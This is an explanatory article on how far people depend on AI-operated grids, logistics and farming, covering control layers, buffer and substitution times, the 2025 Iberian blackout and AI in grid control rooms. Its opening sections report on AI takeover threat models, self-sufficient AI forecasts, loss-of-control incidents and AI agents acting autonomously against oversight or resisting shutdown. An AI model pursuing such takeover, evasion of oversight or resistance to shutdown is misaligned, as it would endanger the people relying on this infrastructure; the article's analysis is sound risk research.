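# Human dependence on AI-operated power grids, logistics and farming

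## What it means for people to depend on AI-run infrastructure

Power grids, ports, warehouses and farms have run on automatic machinery for decades. Some of the software that operates them now contains artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that learned their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by engineers. People depend on AI-run infrastructure to the extent that they could not keep the power on or the shops stocked if those models stopped working. Measuring that dependence is mostly an engineering problem, but whether it gives anyone power over the people who depend on the infrastructure is a question of bargaining. The better-known half of that question is about AI's dependence on people.

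AI systems need people to run the power grids that supply their data centres. In *A TAI which kills all humans might …* (TAI stands for transformative AI), the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would therefore lose its electricity, and later its hardware. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few firms at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. AI Impacts accepts that a capable enough system might learn these trades, but says it would have to practise first, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims.

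This limit may not last. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems with the mines, factories, power plants and robots it needs to keep copying itself if every human died. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of fifty years and less than a 10% chance in the first twenty. They differ mainly over what holds robots back: Cotra suspects it is limited intelligence, while Lee points to clumsy hands and the cost of repairs. Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND, writing in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*), lists the ability to keep going without human support as one of four things an AI would need to wipe people out. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI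 could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already beyond control would not need to hurry.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that "the dependencies run both ways." If a city cannot get electricity or food without AI systems, cutting off those systems also hurts the city, so the threat to shut them down is weaker. Such dependence can create leverage, the ability to obtain concessions because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. An AI system might hold that leverage, but so might the company that sells the software or the government that company answers to.

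### The layers of control

A label such as "AI-run grid" covers equipment that works at very different speeds and in very different ways. Engineers usually sort this equipment with the Purdue Model, which has levels from 0 (sensors and motors) to 5 (the company's business network). Four broader layers are enough to show where the AI is.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
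| Physical protection | Cuts off equipment before it breaks or injures someone | Relay that opens a circuit breaker; emergency stop on a conveyor | Thousandths of a second to a second |
| Fast automatic control | Holds a quantity at its target by measuring, comparing and correcting | Generator output; motor speed; the steering of a tractor | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Supervisory software | Collects readings from many controllers, shows them to operators, sends out new targets | Grid control room; warehouse control system | Seconds to minutes |
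| Scheduling and planning | Settles in advance what should run, move or grow | Tomorrow's power stations; lorry routes; planting dates | Hours to months |

The computers and networks in the top three rows of the table are operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment. Planning often runs on ordinary office IT, which is one reason an office IT problem can stop lorries that are in working order.

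Conventional automation can do the work at each of these layers using fixed rules, classical feedback or mathematical optimisation, without a learned model. An AI controller is a system containing a learned model whose output sets, or in practice decides, what the equipment does. If an operator approves every recommendation within two seconds, for example, the recommendations in practice determine what the equipment does. A model that only warns of a worn bearing does not control the equipment.

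Official definitions are broader than this. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from five other countries. The agencies count statistical modelling and algorithmic calculation as AI techniques, and note that engineers have used them in critical infrastructure for many years. By that definition, people have depended on AI since before most of them had heard of it, and the question of what that dependence means is no longer interesting. The agencies limit their advice, however, to machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

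The agencies' survey of the Purdue levels is still the most convenient guide to where learned models are used. At the supervisory levels, models check for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and suggest actions to operators. Language models mostly stay in the business network, where they work at most with data exported from the company's operational technology (OT). At lower levels, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. Some of those would count as AI controllers in the strict sense. The survey mixes established uses with potential ones, though, so it shows where learned models can be used but not how many are in use.

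ERCOT, the operator that manages 90% of Texas's electric load, lists two machine-learning tools in current use in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible users, and the other flags unusual movements in market prices. Neither tool operates grid equipment. A bad forecast may lead schedulers to line up too few power stations, but an older statistical method could replace the forecasting tool, with larger errors.

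Machine learning for power system protection is still at the research stage. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covered 119 studies and found high accuracy on simulated data but little validation on real grids. Even detectors with near-perfect scores can differ widely in how often they miss faults. A protection relay can fail by disconnecting a healthy line or by leaving a faulty one connected. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. All three scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the usual statistical measure. With false alarms held to about one in a thousand time windows, the best detector missed 0.007% of the windows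 that contained a developed fault, and the worst missed 1.99%, roughly 280 times as many.

The detectors were fast, with median delays under two milliseconds, but in 11 to 17% of the episodes they signalled a fault at least once after it had cleared. The simulations contained no harmless disturbances, such as an engineer switching on a transformer, so it is unknown how often the detectors would cut off a healthy line in ordinary operation. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that evaluations often assume measurements look alike wherever a relay sits, though on real grids they may not.

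If every learned model stopped working tonight, the devices that keep a short circuit from destroying a substation would almost certainly keep working. This is less certain for the layers above them. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026) describes manufacturers and grid operators moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, with some companies exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee doesn't say how many companies are doing this, and the company he runs, Dragos, sells security for such systems, though that also puts him in a good position to see adoption early.

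### Using a system and needing it

Figures on AI adoption measure how much people use AI, which is weak evidence that they need it. A haulier may consult a routing model every morning and then take the road it would have taken anyway. If the model saves 5% on fuel, the haulier would be worse off without it. But the haulier can't do without the model only if nobody at the depot could plan the routes another way before the freight spoils.

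Spending on a supplier can be a poor guide to how much a company depends on it, and the best evidence for this comes from car manufacturing rather than AI. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) modelled Ford's suppliers, removed one site at a time, and calculated the company's best response. Ford could have lost any one of 2,773 of the 4,534 sites without losing any vehicle production. Losing any one of another 408 would have caused very high losses, and some of the large exposures were to suppliers on whom Ford spent relatively little. The published figures are based on masked company data. They also assume that Ford would respond optimally, which no firm does in a crisis, so the real exposure was probably worse. The size of an AI contract is unlikely to be a better guide to dependence.

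### Buffer time and substitution time

The Ford study used two clocks. "Time-to-survive" is the longest the system can run without loss once a site is down, and "time-to-recover" is how long that site needs to return to full function. For infrastructure, where the worry is harm to people and a rough substitute will often do, two close relatives fit better:

- **Buffer time** is how long users can go without a service before serious harm begins.
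- **Substitution time** is how long it takes to restore an adequate service by other means.

Where substitution time is longer than buffer time, the users have a **critical dependence**.

A supermarket holds two days of stock. If its ordering system fails on Monday morning and a replacement takes five days, the shelves will be bare from Wednesday morning until Saturday morning. The shop depends critically on its ordering system because the substitution time (five days) is longer than the buffer time (two days).

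Suppose instead that the staff can order by telephone and get 60% of their normal deliveries that way. This is a fallback mode, a planned way of running without the usual software, normally at lower output or higher cost. The stock now drains at 40% of the usual rate and lasts 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 days, which is just enough. More generally, a fallback that supplies a fraction *f* of normal demand stretches a buffer of *B* days to *B* ÷ (1 − *f*). It has to start at once, however. If the staff spend Monday hunting for the wholesaler's number, they use up a full day of stock, and what remains lasts only until Thursday evening. (All this averages over products. Milk will run out before tinned beans.)

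The arithmetic is the same whether or not the ordering system contains AI, so it is easy to blame the wrong component. Suppose a learned model predicts how much bread the shop will sell, and ordinary software turns the prediction into an order. If only the model fails, and staff can type in last week's sales instead, they can replace the prediction in a few minutes. The shop then depends critically on its software but not on its AI.

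Estimates of substitution time tend to be too short. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be optimistic about their own recovery, and they had Ford look first for the sites with the shortest survival time, where an optimistic answer would do the most damage. They also point out that when a supplier fails one customer, it has often failed several, who then turn to the same backups. The five-day estimate is for one supermarket with a broken system. If the same software stops four thousand supermarkets, they will all call the same wholesalers, and substitution will probably take longer.

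The method has had one public trial. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports that in February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the method to predict that Covid-19 would force factory shutdowns across the United States and Europe in mid-March, when stocks ran out. The shutdowns came when predicted, but the first lockdowns began at the same time and could also have caused them, so this is not a very clean test.

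### Three ways to lose a service

People who depend critically on an AI-run service are exposed to harm if it stops, but they are harmed only if the outage outlasts the buffer. If engineers restore a supermarket's old system before its stock runs out, for example, nobody goes without bread. The factors that determine how long an outage lasts depend on why the service stopped.

AI-run infrastructure may fail because of a bug, a storm, or conditions absent from the model's training data. The length of the outage then depends on repair crews, and everyone involved wants it to end. Outage records and drills are good evidence about such failures because the next one will probably resemble earlier ones. Infrastructure could also fail if, as Lee worries, an AI vendor disappears overnight in a market correction, but then there would be no repair crew to restore service.

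An owner or a state may instead withdraw the service on purpose. Whoever does so chooses how long the outage lasts and can demand something in return for ending it, which gives them leverage over the people who depend on the service. Records of ordinary outages are little help in judging this risk, because in those the vendor is trying to restore the service. The risk depends on who can switch the equipment off remotely, which laws bind them, and what they would lose by doing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some operational technology (OT) devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government against the customer's interests. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over disabling its AI features.

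The last possibility is that the AI system itself acts against the people who rely on it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. This definition excludes most of the learned models described above. A fault detector that trips the wrong breaker, for example, is malfunctioning, not carrying out a plan. Attacks by people who use AI as a tool are a separate risk, and could black out even a grid that contains no AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats these attacks separately from failures of AI inside infrastructure.

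Evidence about whether an AI might act on its own has to come from what general-purpose systems can do, what they have done when given the chance, and which equipment they can reach. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. The same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and models have improved a good deal since the safety report came out early in the year. Limited access may be the stronger barrier for now, because general-purpose models are mostly in the business network, while the models closest to the machinery are small and do one job. The AI agents that Lee describes at battery and wind farms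 would begin to bring general-purpose models closer to the machinery.

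## How a power grid is kept in balance from second to second

Power grids store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Every large conventional generator on a grid turns in step with the current. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if customers draw less, it rises. Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage when the frequency strays too far, so grid operators normally keep it within a few tenths of a hertz of its standard value.

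Second-to-second balancing would be harder for people to take over than almost any other job in infrastructure, because much of it happens faster than anyone can react. Conventional automation does this work nearly everywhere.

### What happens after a power station trips

When a large power station suddenly disconnects, or "trips", the other generators keep spinning, and at first the missing power comes from the energy of their rotors, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes. This stored energy is the grid's inertia, and it slows the fall in frequency without stopping it. Inertia is a physical characteristic of the rotating machines, not a control action (Western Interstate Energy Board, 2016), so a software fault can't remove it as long as the machines keep turning.

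The first deliberate correction usually comes from governors, the devices that let more steam, water or gas into a turbine. They follow a rule called droop, which raises a station's output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a droop of 5%, a common setting, a 5% fall in frequency (2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid) would raise output by the station's full rating, so a fall of 0.1 Hz raises it by 4% of that rating. If stations with a combined rating of 40 gigawatts (GW) respond this way and have capacity to spare, they replace a lost 1.5 GW once the frequency has dropped by a little under 0.1 Hz. Each governor measures the frequency at its own station, so droop needs no communication between stations, and mechanical governors with spinning weights did the job long before computers existed.

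Droop leaves the frequency slightly low, however, because the governors supply the extra power only while the frequency is below target. Under automatic generation control, a central computer corrects this by measuring the remaining error and any unplanned flow across the grid's borders, then sending new output targets to selected stations. Economic dispatch then calculates the cheapest mix of stations that can meet demand without overloading a line. Switching to that mix frees the emergency reserves for the next trip. Operators do the remaining tasks, such as starting a standby station or ringing a neighbouring control room.

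| Stage | What happens | Typical time scale | Could people do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Rotors slow down and release energy | Immediate | No, but it needs no control |
| Droop response | Governors raise output as frequency falls | Starts within a second or two, complete in about 30 seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control | A central computer sends stations new targets | A signal every few seconds, with frequency back to normal in 5 to 15 minutes | Roughly, by telephone |
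| Economic dispatch | An optimisation program picks the cheapest workable mix | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Operator action | Staff start stations, switch lines and call other control rooms | Minutes to hours | They already do |

AI tools for forecasting and dispatch belong mostly to the slower end of this table, where a person has time to disagree with them.

### How quickly the frequency falls

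A short formula gives the rate at which frequency starts to fall after a trip:

**initial rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)**

The factor of 2 arises because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. Engineers measure the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds (GWs). One gigawatt-second can supply 1 GW for one second.

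If a 50 Hz grid loses 1.5 GW of generation while its rotors hold 150 GWs of kinetic energy, the frequency starts to fall at 1.5 × 50 ÷ (2 × 150) = 0.25 Hz per second. With only 45 GWs, perhaps because solar panels have displaced most of the conventional stations at midday, the rate is 1.5 × 50 ÷ (2 × 45) = 0.83 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency falls by 1 Hz in 4 seconds with the higher inertia and in 1.2 seconds with the lower.

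In continental Europe, automatic schemes begin to cut off blocks of customers at 49 Hz to save the rest of the grid. That is a fall of 1 Hz, or 2%, from the normal 50 Hz, so the rotors have by then released only about 4% of their energy. The larger store of 150 GWs therefore provides about 6 GWs of usable energy, and the smaller one less than 2 GWs.

An operator might notice an alarm within 1.2 seconds, but many governors would barely have begun to move their valves, so a grid with little inertia needs something faster than ordinary droop response. *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs*, a white paper from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the usual solution of injecting power faster while the frequency is still falling. Batteries are good at this. In the 45 GWs example, if a battery supplied 1 GW after half a second,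 the frequency would take 2.6 seconds to fall by 1 Hz instead of 1.2, giving the governors more time to act. More generally, according to the American national laboratory NLR, electronic devices can measure frequency and respond in fractions of a second, so a grid with enough of them needs less inertia.

### What inverters change

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current for the grid by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Modern wind turbines have heavy rotors, but power electronics sit between the rotor and the grid. Engineers call all of these inverter-based resources. They do not release stored energy when the frequency falls unless they are programmed to, so the grid has less inertia whenever they replace conventional power stations.

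Inverters also depend much more on settings than steam turbines do. A turbine's first response to a disturbance depends on its mass, which nobody can change by mistake. An inverter responds as it is programmed to, and disconnects itself at a programmed voltage or frequency. Good settings can make it faster and more precise than any turbine, but a bad default setting may be present in every unit a manufacturer has sold. In some cases the manufacturer can change the setting remotely. Grid operators used to deal with a few hundred power stations whose staff they could telephone. Now the grid also includes millions of small solar units, many of them on the roofs of people who are unfamiliar with these settings.

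Engineers can make up for lost inertia without AI. Most inverters in use today are "grid-following". They measure the voltage wave on the grid and feed in current to match it, so something else has to produce the wave. A grid-forming inverter produces its own. When a nearby generator trips, extra current flows out of the inverter at once, up to the limit of its electronics and of the battery or other source behind it. The control method is classical feedback. In Spain the obstacle seems to be regulation. The solar trade association UNEF (2026) says that renewable plants are technically capable of inertia-type services but that the rules for grid-forming were still pending in April. UNEF has an interest in making this claim because its members would be paid for such services.

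The other remedy, which is older and heavier, is the synchronous condenser, essentially a generator with no turbine. The grid keeps its rotor turning, and the machine drives no load. It provides inertia and continuous voltage regulation, according to Rinnovabili, an Italian energy news site.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that zero-carbon sources supplied 98.8% of Britain's electricity for half an hour on 22 April 2026. That figure includes nuclear and biomass stations, which have large rotors. The grid operator still always runs some stations, typically gas-fired, to keep the grid stable. It expects to do without them only for short trial periods at first.

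### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The worst European blackout in more than twenty years began with a voltage problem, not a frequency problem. Frequency is nearly the same all over a grid, but voltage varies from place to place and is controlled separately. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing any net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines supply a good deal of reactive power when they carry little current, so high voltage is a familiar problem on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

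28 April 2025 was a sunny Monday, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and switching lines back in, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes what happened next in its 472-page *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the same sequence in a summary of the report.

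| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
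| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian grid is dead |

The grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the Granada trip. The order of events in between is partly a reconstruction. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings, and that the timestamps on some of the data were not synchronized closely enough to establish an exact sequence.

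Losing generators pushed the voltage up because it also removed the reactive power they had been absorbing. Spanish rules had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, meaning a constant ratio between the useful power they sent out and the reactive power they absorbed. At a power factor of 0.98, the absorbing end of the permitted range, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, whatever the voltage. The 500 MW reduction at 12:32 could therefore have removed up to about 100 Mvar of absorption just as the grid needed more of it. A plant that trips stops absorbing altogether. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of how operators might detect such cascades early, describes how each trip raised the voltage at the protective relays of neighbouring plants until those tripped as well.

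Spain's voltage limits left little margin before relays disconnected generators. Most European grids keep their 400-kilovolt (kV) lines at or below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some were set to disconnect earlier than the rules permitted. The high-voltage side of the Granada transformer was at only 417.9 kV, according to the panel's slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, gives the likely explanation that voltage on the main grid was rising too quickly for mechanical tap changers to correct it on the transformer's other side. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish generating companies, paid for the review, which may have influenced its criticism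 of the grid operator.

Rooftop solar made things worse, though the exact amount is unknown. Data from two inverter manufacturers show small systems tripping as the voltage rose. pv magazine reports that the local grid companies had no access to measured output for units below 1 MW, so control room operators could see the effect only as an unexplained rise in demand.

Until 12:33:19 the peninsula was still in step with the rest of the continent and its problem was too much voltage, so the frequency formula above does not explain how the incident started. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish transmission grid, says that inertia (stored energy divided by the capacity of the generators, in seconds) was above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends just before the incident. The company had an interest in saying so, but the panel agrees on the main point. It found, in a passage that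 UKERC quotes, that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

The emergency schemes worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, and the danger here was overvoltage. They disconnect customers when frequency is low, which is taken as a sign of such a shortage. This also unloads the lines, which tends to raise voltage, and EPRI thinks the schemes may have made the overvoltage worse.

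### The automation that was missing

Spain could have absorbed much more reactive power with its shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. There wasn't enough time for someone to decide to reconnect those reactors and then switch each one manually.

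Staff took more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage over the morning, most of them on reactors and lines, according to EPRI. Computer tools that warn operators about the consequences of a switching action typically run every five or ten minutes, so operators working quickly can take several actions before a warning appears. Which tools the Spanish control room had and what they showed is not public.

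The missing automation was an ordinary local controller, which measures the voltage and connects the reactor if the voltage stays above a threshold. France has such controllers on about half of its comparable equipment. EPRI notes that when a fault in Sweden lasted seven seconds in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. None of these schemes learns from data. The panel recommends that grid operators automate their reactors, and ENTSO-E describes the remedies in the report as "already technologically deployable".

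An AI model in the control room would have faced the same obstacles as the staff. It could not have switched reactors that had no automatic control, and it would have had no better data about the rooftops. It might have warned of the danger earlier in the morning, but so might a conventional alarm for rapid voltage changes. The operators' recorded calls suggest they already knew they were short of voltage control in the south.

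The blackout is good evidence that manual control can be the weak point of a modern grid, so handing control to people is not a safe fallback for every task. It is weaker evidence for automation in general, because automatic relays caused every trip in the cascade and fixed power factor is itself a poor automatic rule. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, which makes automatic reactors a plausible remedy. The simulations do not prove that reactors alone would have been enough, because some conventional generators were also absorbing less reactive power than their instructions required.

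Who should have prevented this is still in dispute, and the panel had no mandate to assign liability. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail". UKERC says the company had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

Those rules are now in force. Since 17 March 2026, renewable plants that pass a technical test can follow voltage instructions from Red Eléctrica in real time. By the end of October, 15 GW of the 32.5 GW that could take part had qualified (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Not all of these plants provide the service continuously. Until more plants qualify, Red Eléctrica holds down the voltage partly by running extra gas-fired stations, which is expensive.

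Spain's government has also approved a €615 million package of grid equipment. The energy ministry (MITECO)'s *El Gobierno aprueba la tercera modificación de aspectos puntales de la planificación* lists 20 new shunt reactors, eight adjustable ones and four e-STATCOMs, electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power almost instantly. The ministry expects the package to save about €450 million a year on gas-fired stations, which would cover its cost in under a year and a half. Separately, Strategic Energy Europe reports plans for eight synchronous condensers, the first on the Spanish mainland.

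### How Spain and Portugal got their power back

After a total blackout, a grid is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity to start up. Engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or perform a "black start", using stations (often hydroelectric) that can start without outside power. Each black-start station feeds a small island of customers. Staff then add generators and customers a little at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance, and join the islands once they are synchronised. An island has very little inertia because so few generators are running, so connecting too large a neighbourhood at once can black it out again.

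Spain restored its grid using both power from neighbouring countries and black starts, in which power stations restart without outside electricity. Red Eléctrica energised its first substation, at Hernani near the French border, with power from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Morocco also supplied power from the south. By 15:30 eight black-start islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in Galicia, Andalusia, Toledo and several other areas, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Portugal restarted from two of its own power stations and reconnected to Spain at 18:36.

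Portugal's transmission grid was restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at about 04:00, after 15.5 hours. Some customers waited somewhat longer, because a substation can be live before every street it serves has power. Red Eléctrica says 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00, after 18.5 hours, while UKERC says the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

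These hours are a substitution time, as defined earlier, and whether they were too long depended on the user. Most households could wait until morning, but railways, traffic signals and telephone networks had far shorter buffer times, and the blackout disrupted all of them. The blackout would probably have lasted longer if the French grid had failed too.

Restoration was also the stage at which people mattered most. Transmission operators could still talk to each other, but voice links failed at local grid companies and power stations, which slowed the work. Small solar plants also slowed it when they reconnected without anyone's control and disturbed the islands. The panel wants grid operators and important generators to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks.

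The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one local grid company and judged the recovery "swift and effective". It also found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some stations in the restart plan were unavailable when needed, and staff had to use others. The European panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, but its recommendations are voluntary.

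## What AI does in grid control rooms today

Learned models in grid control rooms mostly make predictions, such as how much electricity people will use at six o'clock or how much the wind farms will produce. Conventional software turns these predictions into proposed instructions for power stations, and in Britain an engineer then decides whether to send them. Few operators use learned models for much beyond prediction. In *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, a talk for the research institute EPRI, Tuohy (2025) saw good ideas across the industry but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption".

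| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What people do | Where learned models stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather, past demand, meter readings | Expected demand, wind and solar output | Correct the forecast if they disagree | Deployed |
| Alarm triage | Alarms and sensor readings | A shorter list with the urgent ones first | Decide how to respond | Mostly proposed |
| Contingency analysis | A model of the grid as it is now | Failures that would overload something | Choose the remedy | Mostly proposed |
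| Dispatch | Forecasts, prices, limits of plants and lines | Instructions to raise or lower output | Release the instructions (Britain) or supervise (Texas) | In development |
| Battery bidding | Price forecasts, the battery's charge | Offers to buy or sell power | Set limits in advance | In commercial use |

### Forecasting

In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances the grid, is responsible for forecasting. According to NESO, its forecasting team prepares a demand figure for every half hour, and staff update the figures by hand during the day. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) describes a replacement tool that was in beta testing in March. A related screen will let control room staff redraw the predicted curve when they disagree with it.

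NESO's *Volta* page on real-time prediction estimates that cutting prediction error by 50 MW, less than 0.2% of Britain's average demand, would save about £43 million. That is roughly 50 MW × 8,760 hours × £100 per megawatt-hour, so it assumes that the improvement lasts all year and that every megawatt-hour of error avoided saves £100.

NESO also uses machine learning to decide how much spare capacity to keep ready. The older method used fixed settings and tended to hold too much. The new one, Dynamic Reserve Setting, estimates the need from demand, wind and the state of the grid. In March 2026, NESO listed it among its recent progress, with a fuller version still to come. If staff routinely buy the amount the model recommends, its output in practice determines how many power stations stand ready when one trips, even though the model doesn't start any itself.

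ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, makes its battery forecasts by averaging the predictions of seven machine-learning models, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. They are advisory, so nobody has to approve them.

Utilities, which run local networks and often power stations too, use AI in similar ways. They use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited their "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

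### Alarms and contingency analysis

One broken line can set off hundreds of alarms, because every substation nearby registers the same disturbance. Alarm triage software groups alarms by cause and puts the urgent ones first, which it can do with conventional rules. Operators have nothing to approve because the output is only a list, but they can't act on an alarm that the software has hidden.

ERCOT lists machine-learning versions of such tools only as possibilities. One would spot readings that don't fit the equipment they come from, and another would trace power swings, like those before the Iberian blackout, to their origin. ERCOT's tool for checking market prices is further along, though it was still in development in August 2025. It looks for errors in the data fed to the dispatch program, which cause most of the odd prices in the Texas market. ERCOT says the existing rule-based check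 could miss some of these errors for more than six months.

In contingency analysis, software takes a model of the current grid, removes one line or power station, and calculates whether anything else would overload. It repeats this for a long list of possible failures. The operator then decides how to make the grid safer, for example by moving generation from one area to another. These calculations are based on the physics of the network and need no learned model, but they take time. ERCOT says a related calculation, which also searches for the cheapest safe way to run the grid, is so slow that staff must limit what they study in real time.

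A learned model could quickly sort through thousands of possible failures and pass only the worrying ones to a slower, more reliable calculation. But if the model marks a serious failure as harmless, that calculation never examines it.

### Bulk dispatch in Britain

British generators choose their own output until an hour before each half-hour trading period. After that, NESO pays them to raise or lower it through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. The main difficulty, according to *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026), is that wind farms in Scotland and the North Sea can produce more than the lines to the south can carry. When that happens, NESO pays some generators in the north to stop and others further south to start.

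An engineer who needs 300 MW could send one instruction to a gas-fired station or sixty to 5 MW batteries. If the engineer has to send each instruction separately, using the gas-fired station is much less work, even when the batteries are cheaper. NESO's Open Balancing Platform, due to go live on 12 December 2023 according to NESO's *Balancing programme* page, reduces this work with a feature called bulk dispatch. An optimiser searches the available batteries and small generators for a good combination and drafts the instructions. NESO says the engineer can then send hundreds of them by pressing one button.

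The platform now also has a broader tool, the National Dispatch Optimiser, which produces advice for the whole country every five minutes. It accounts for power line limits and chooses energy and frequency response together. In March 2026 NESO was running it in parallel with the older technology it will replace.

NESO describes both tools as optimisers, which would make them conventional automation rather than AI. They could run on forecasts made without machine learning. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has gone further in automating dispatch, also with conventional software. Its dispatch program sends power stations new targets about every five minutes, and nobody approves each one.

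Britain will depend more on the new platform as NESO retires its older systems. NESO plans to move all balancing functions to the new platform and shut down the last of the older systems by about spring 2028. Until then, the older software provides a partial fallback. After that, NESO will rely more on the new platform's own resilience, so it has spread the platform across several data centres.

### What an engineer approves with one click

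If an engineer has five minutes to check 200 instructions before the next set of advice arrives, that leaves 1.5 seconds for each, which is too little to look up a battery's recent behaviour or ask its owner a question. The engineer can still check the total, the cost and the area, and can refuse the whole list, but approving the individual instructions is a formality. This is often sensible, since one wrong instruction to a 5 MW battery hardly matters to a national grid.

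Judging each line on its own stops being sensible when the same error affects every line. If 200 batteries are each listed at 5 MW, 10% more than they can deliver, the engineer sees 1,000 MW but gets about 910 MW. Each battery is short by less than half a megawatt, so no single line looks wrong.

NESO found an error of this type before it could do much harm. While preparing new rules under which batteries report how much energy they can deliver, it asked eight organisations for two days of operating data from 19 units. The reported figures were too high because they included energy already committed to other services, so NESO changed the method. An engineer reviewing a finished list of instructions would have had little chance of noticing this, so testing the inputs was a better safeguard than the approval. The Texas pricing errors also came from bad inputs, and some could last for months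 even though people were watching the market.

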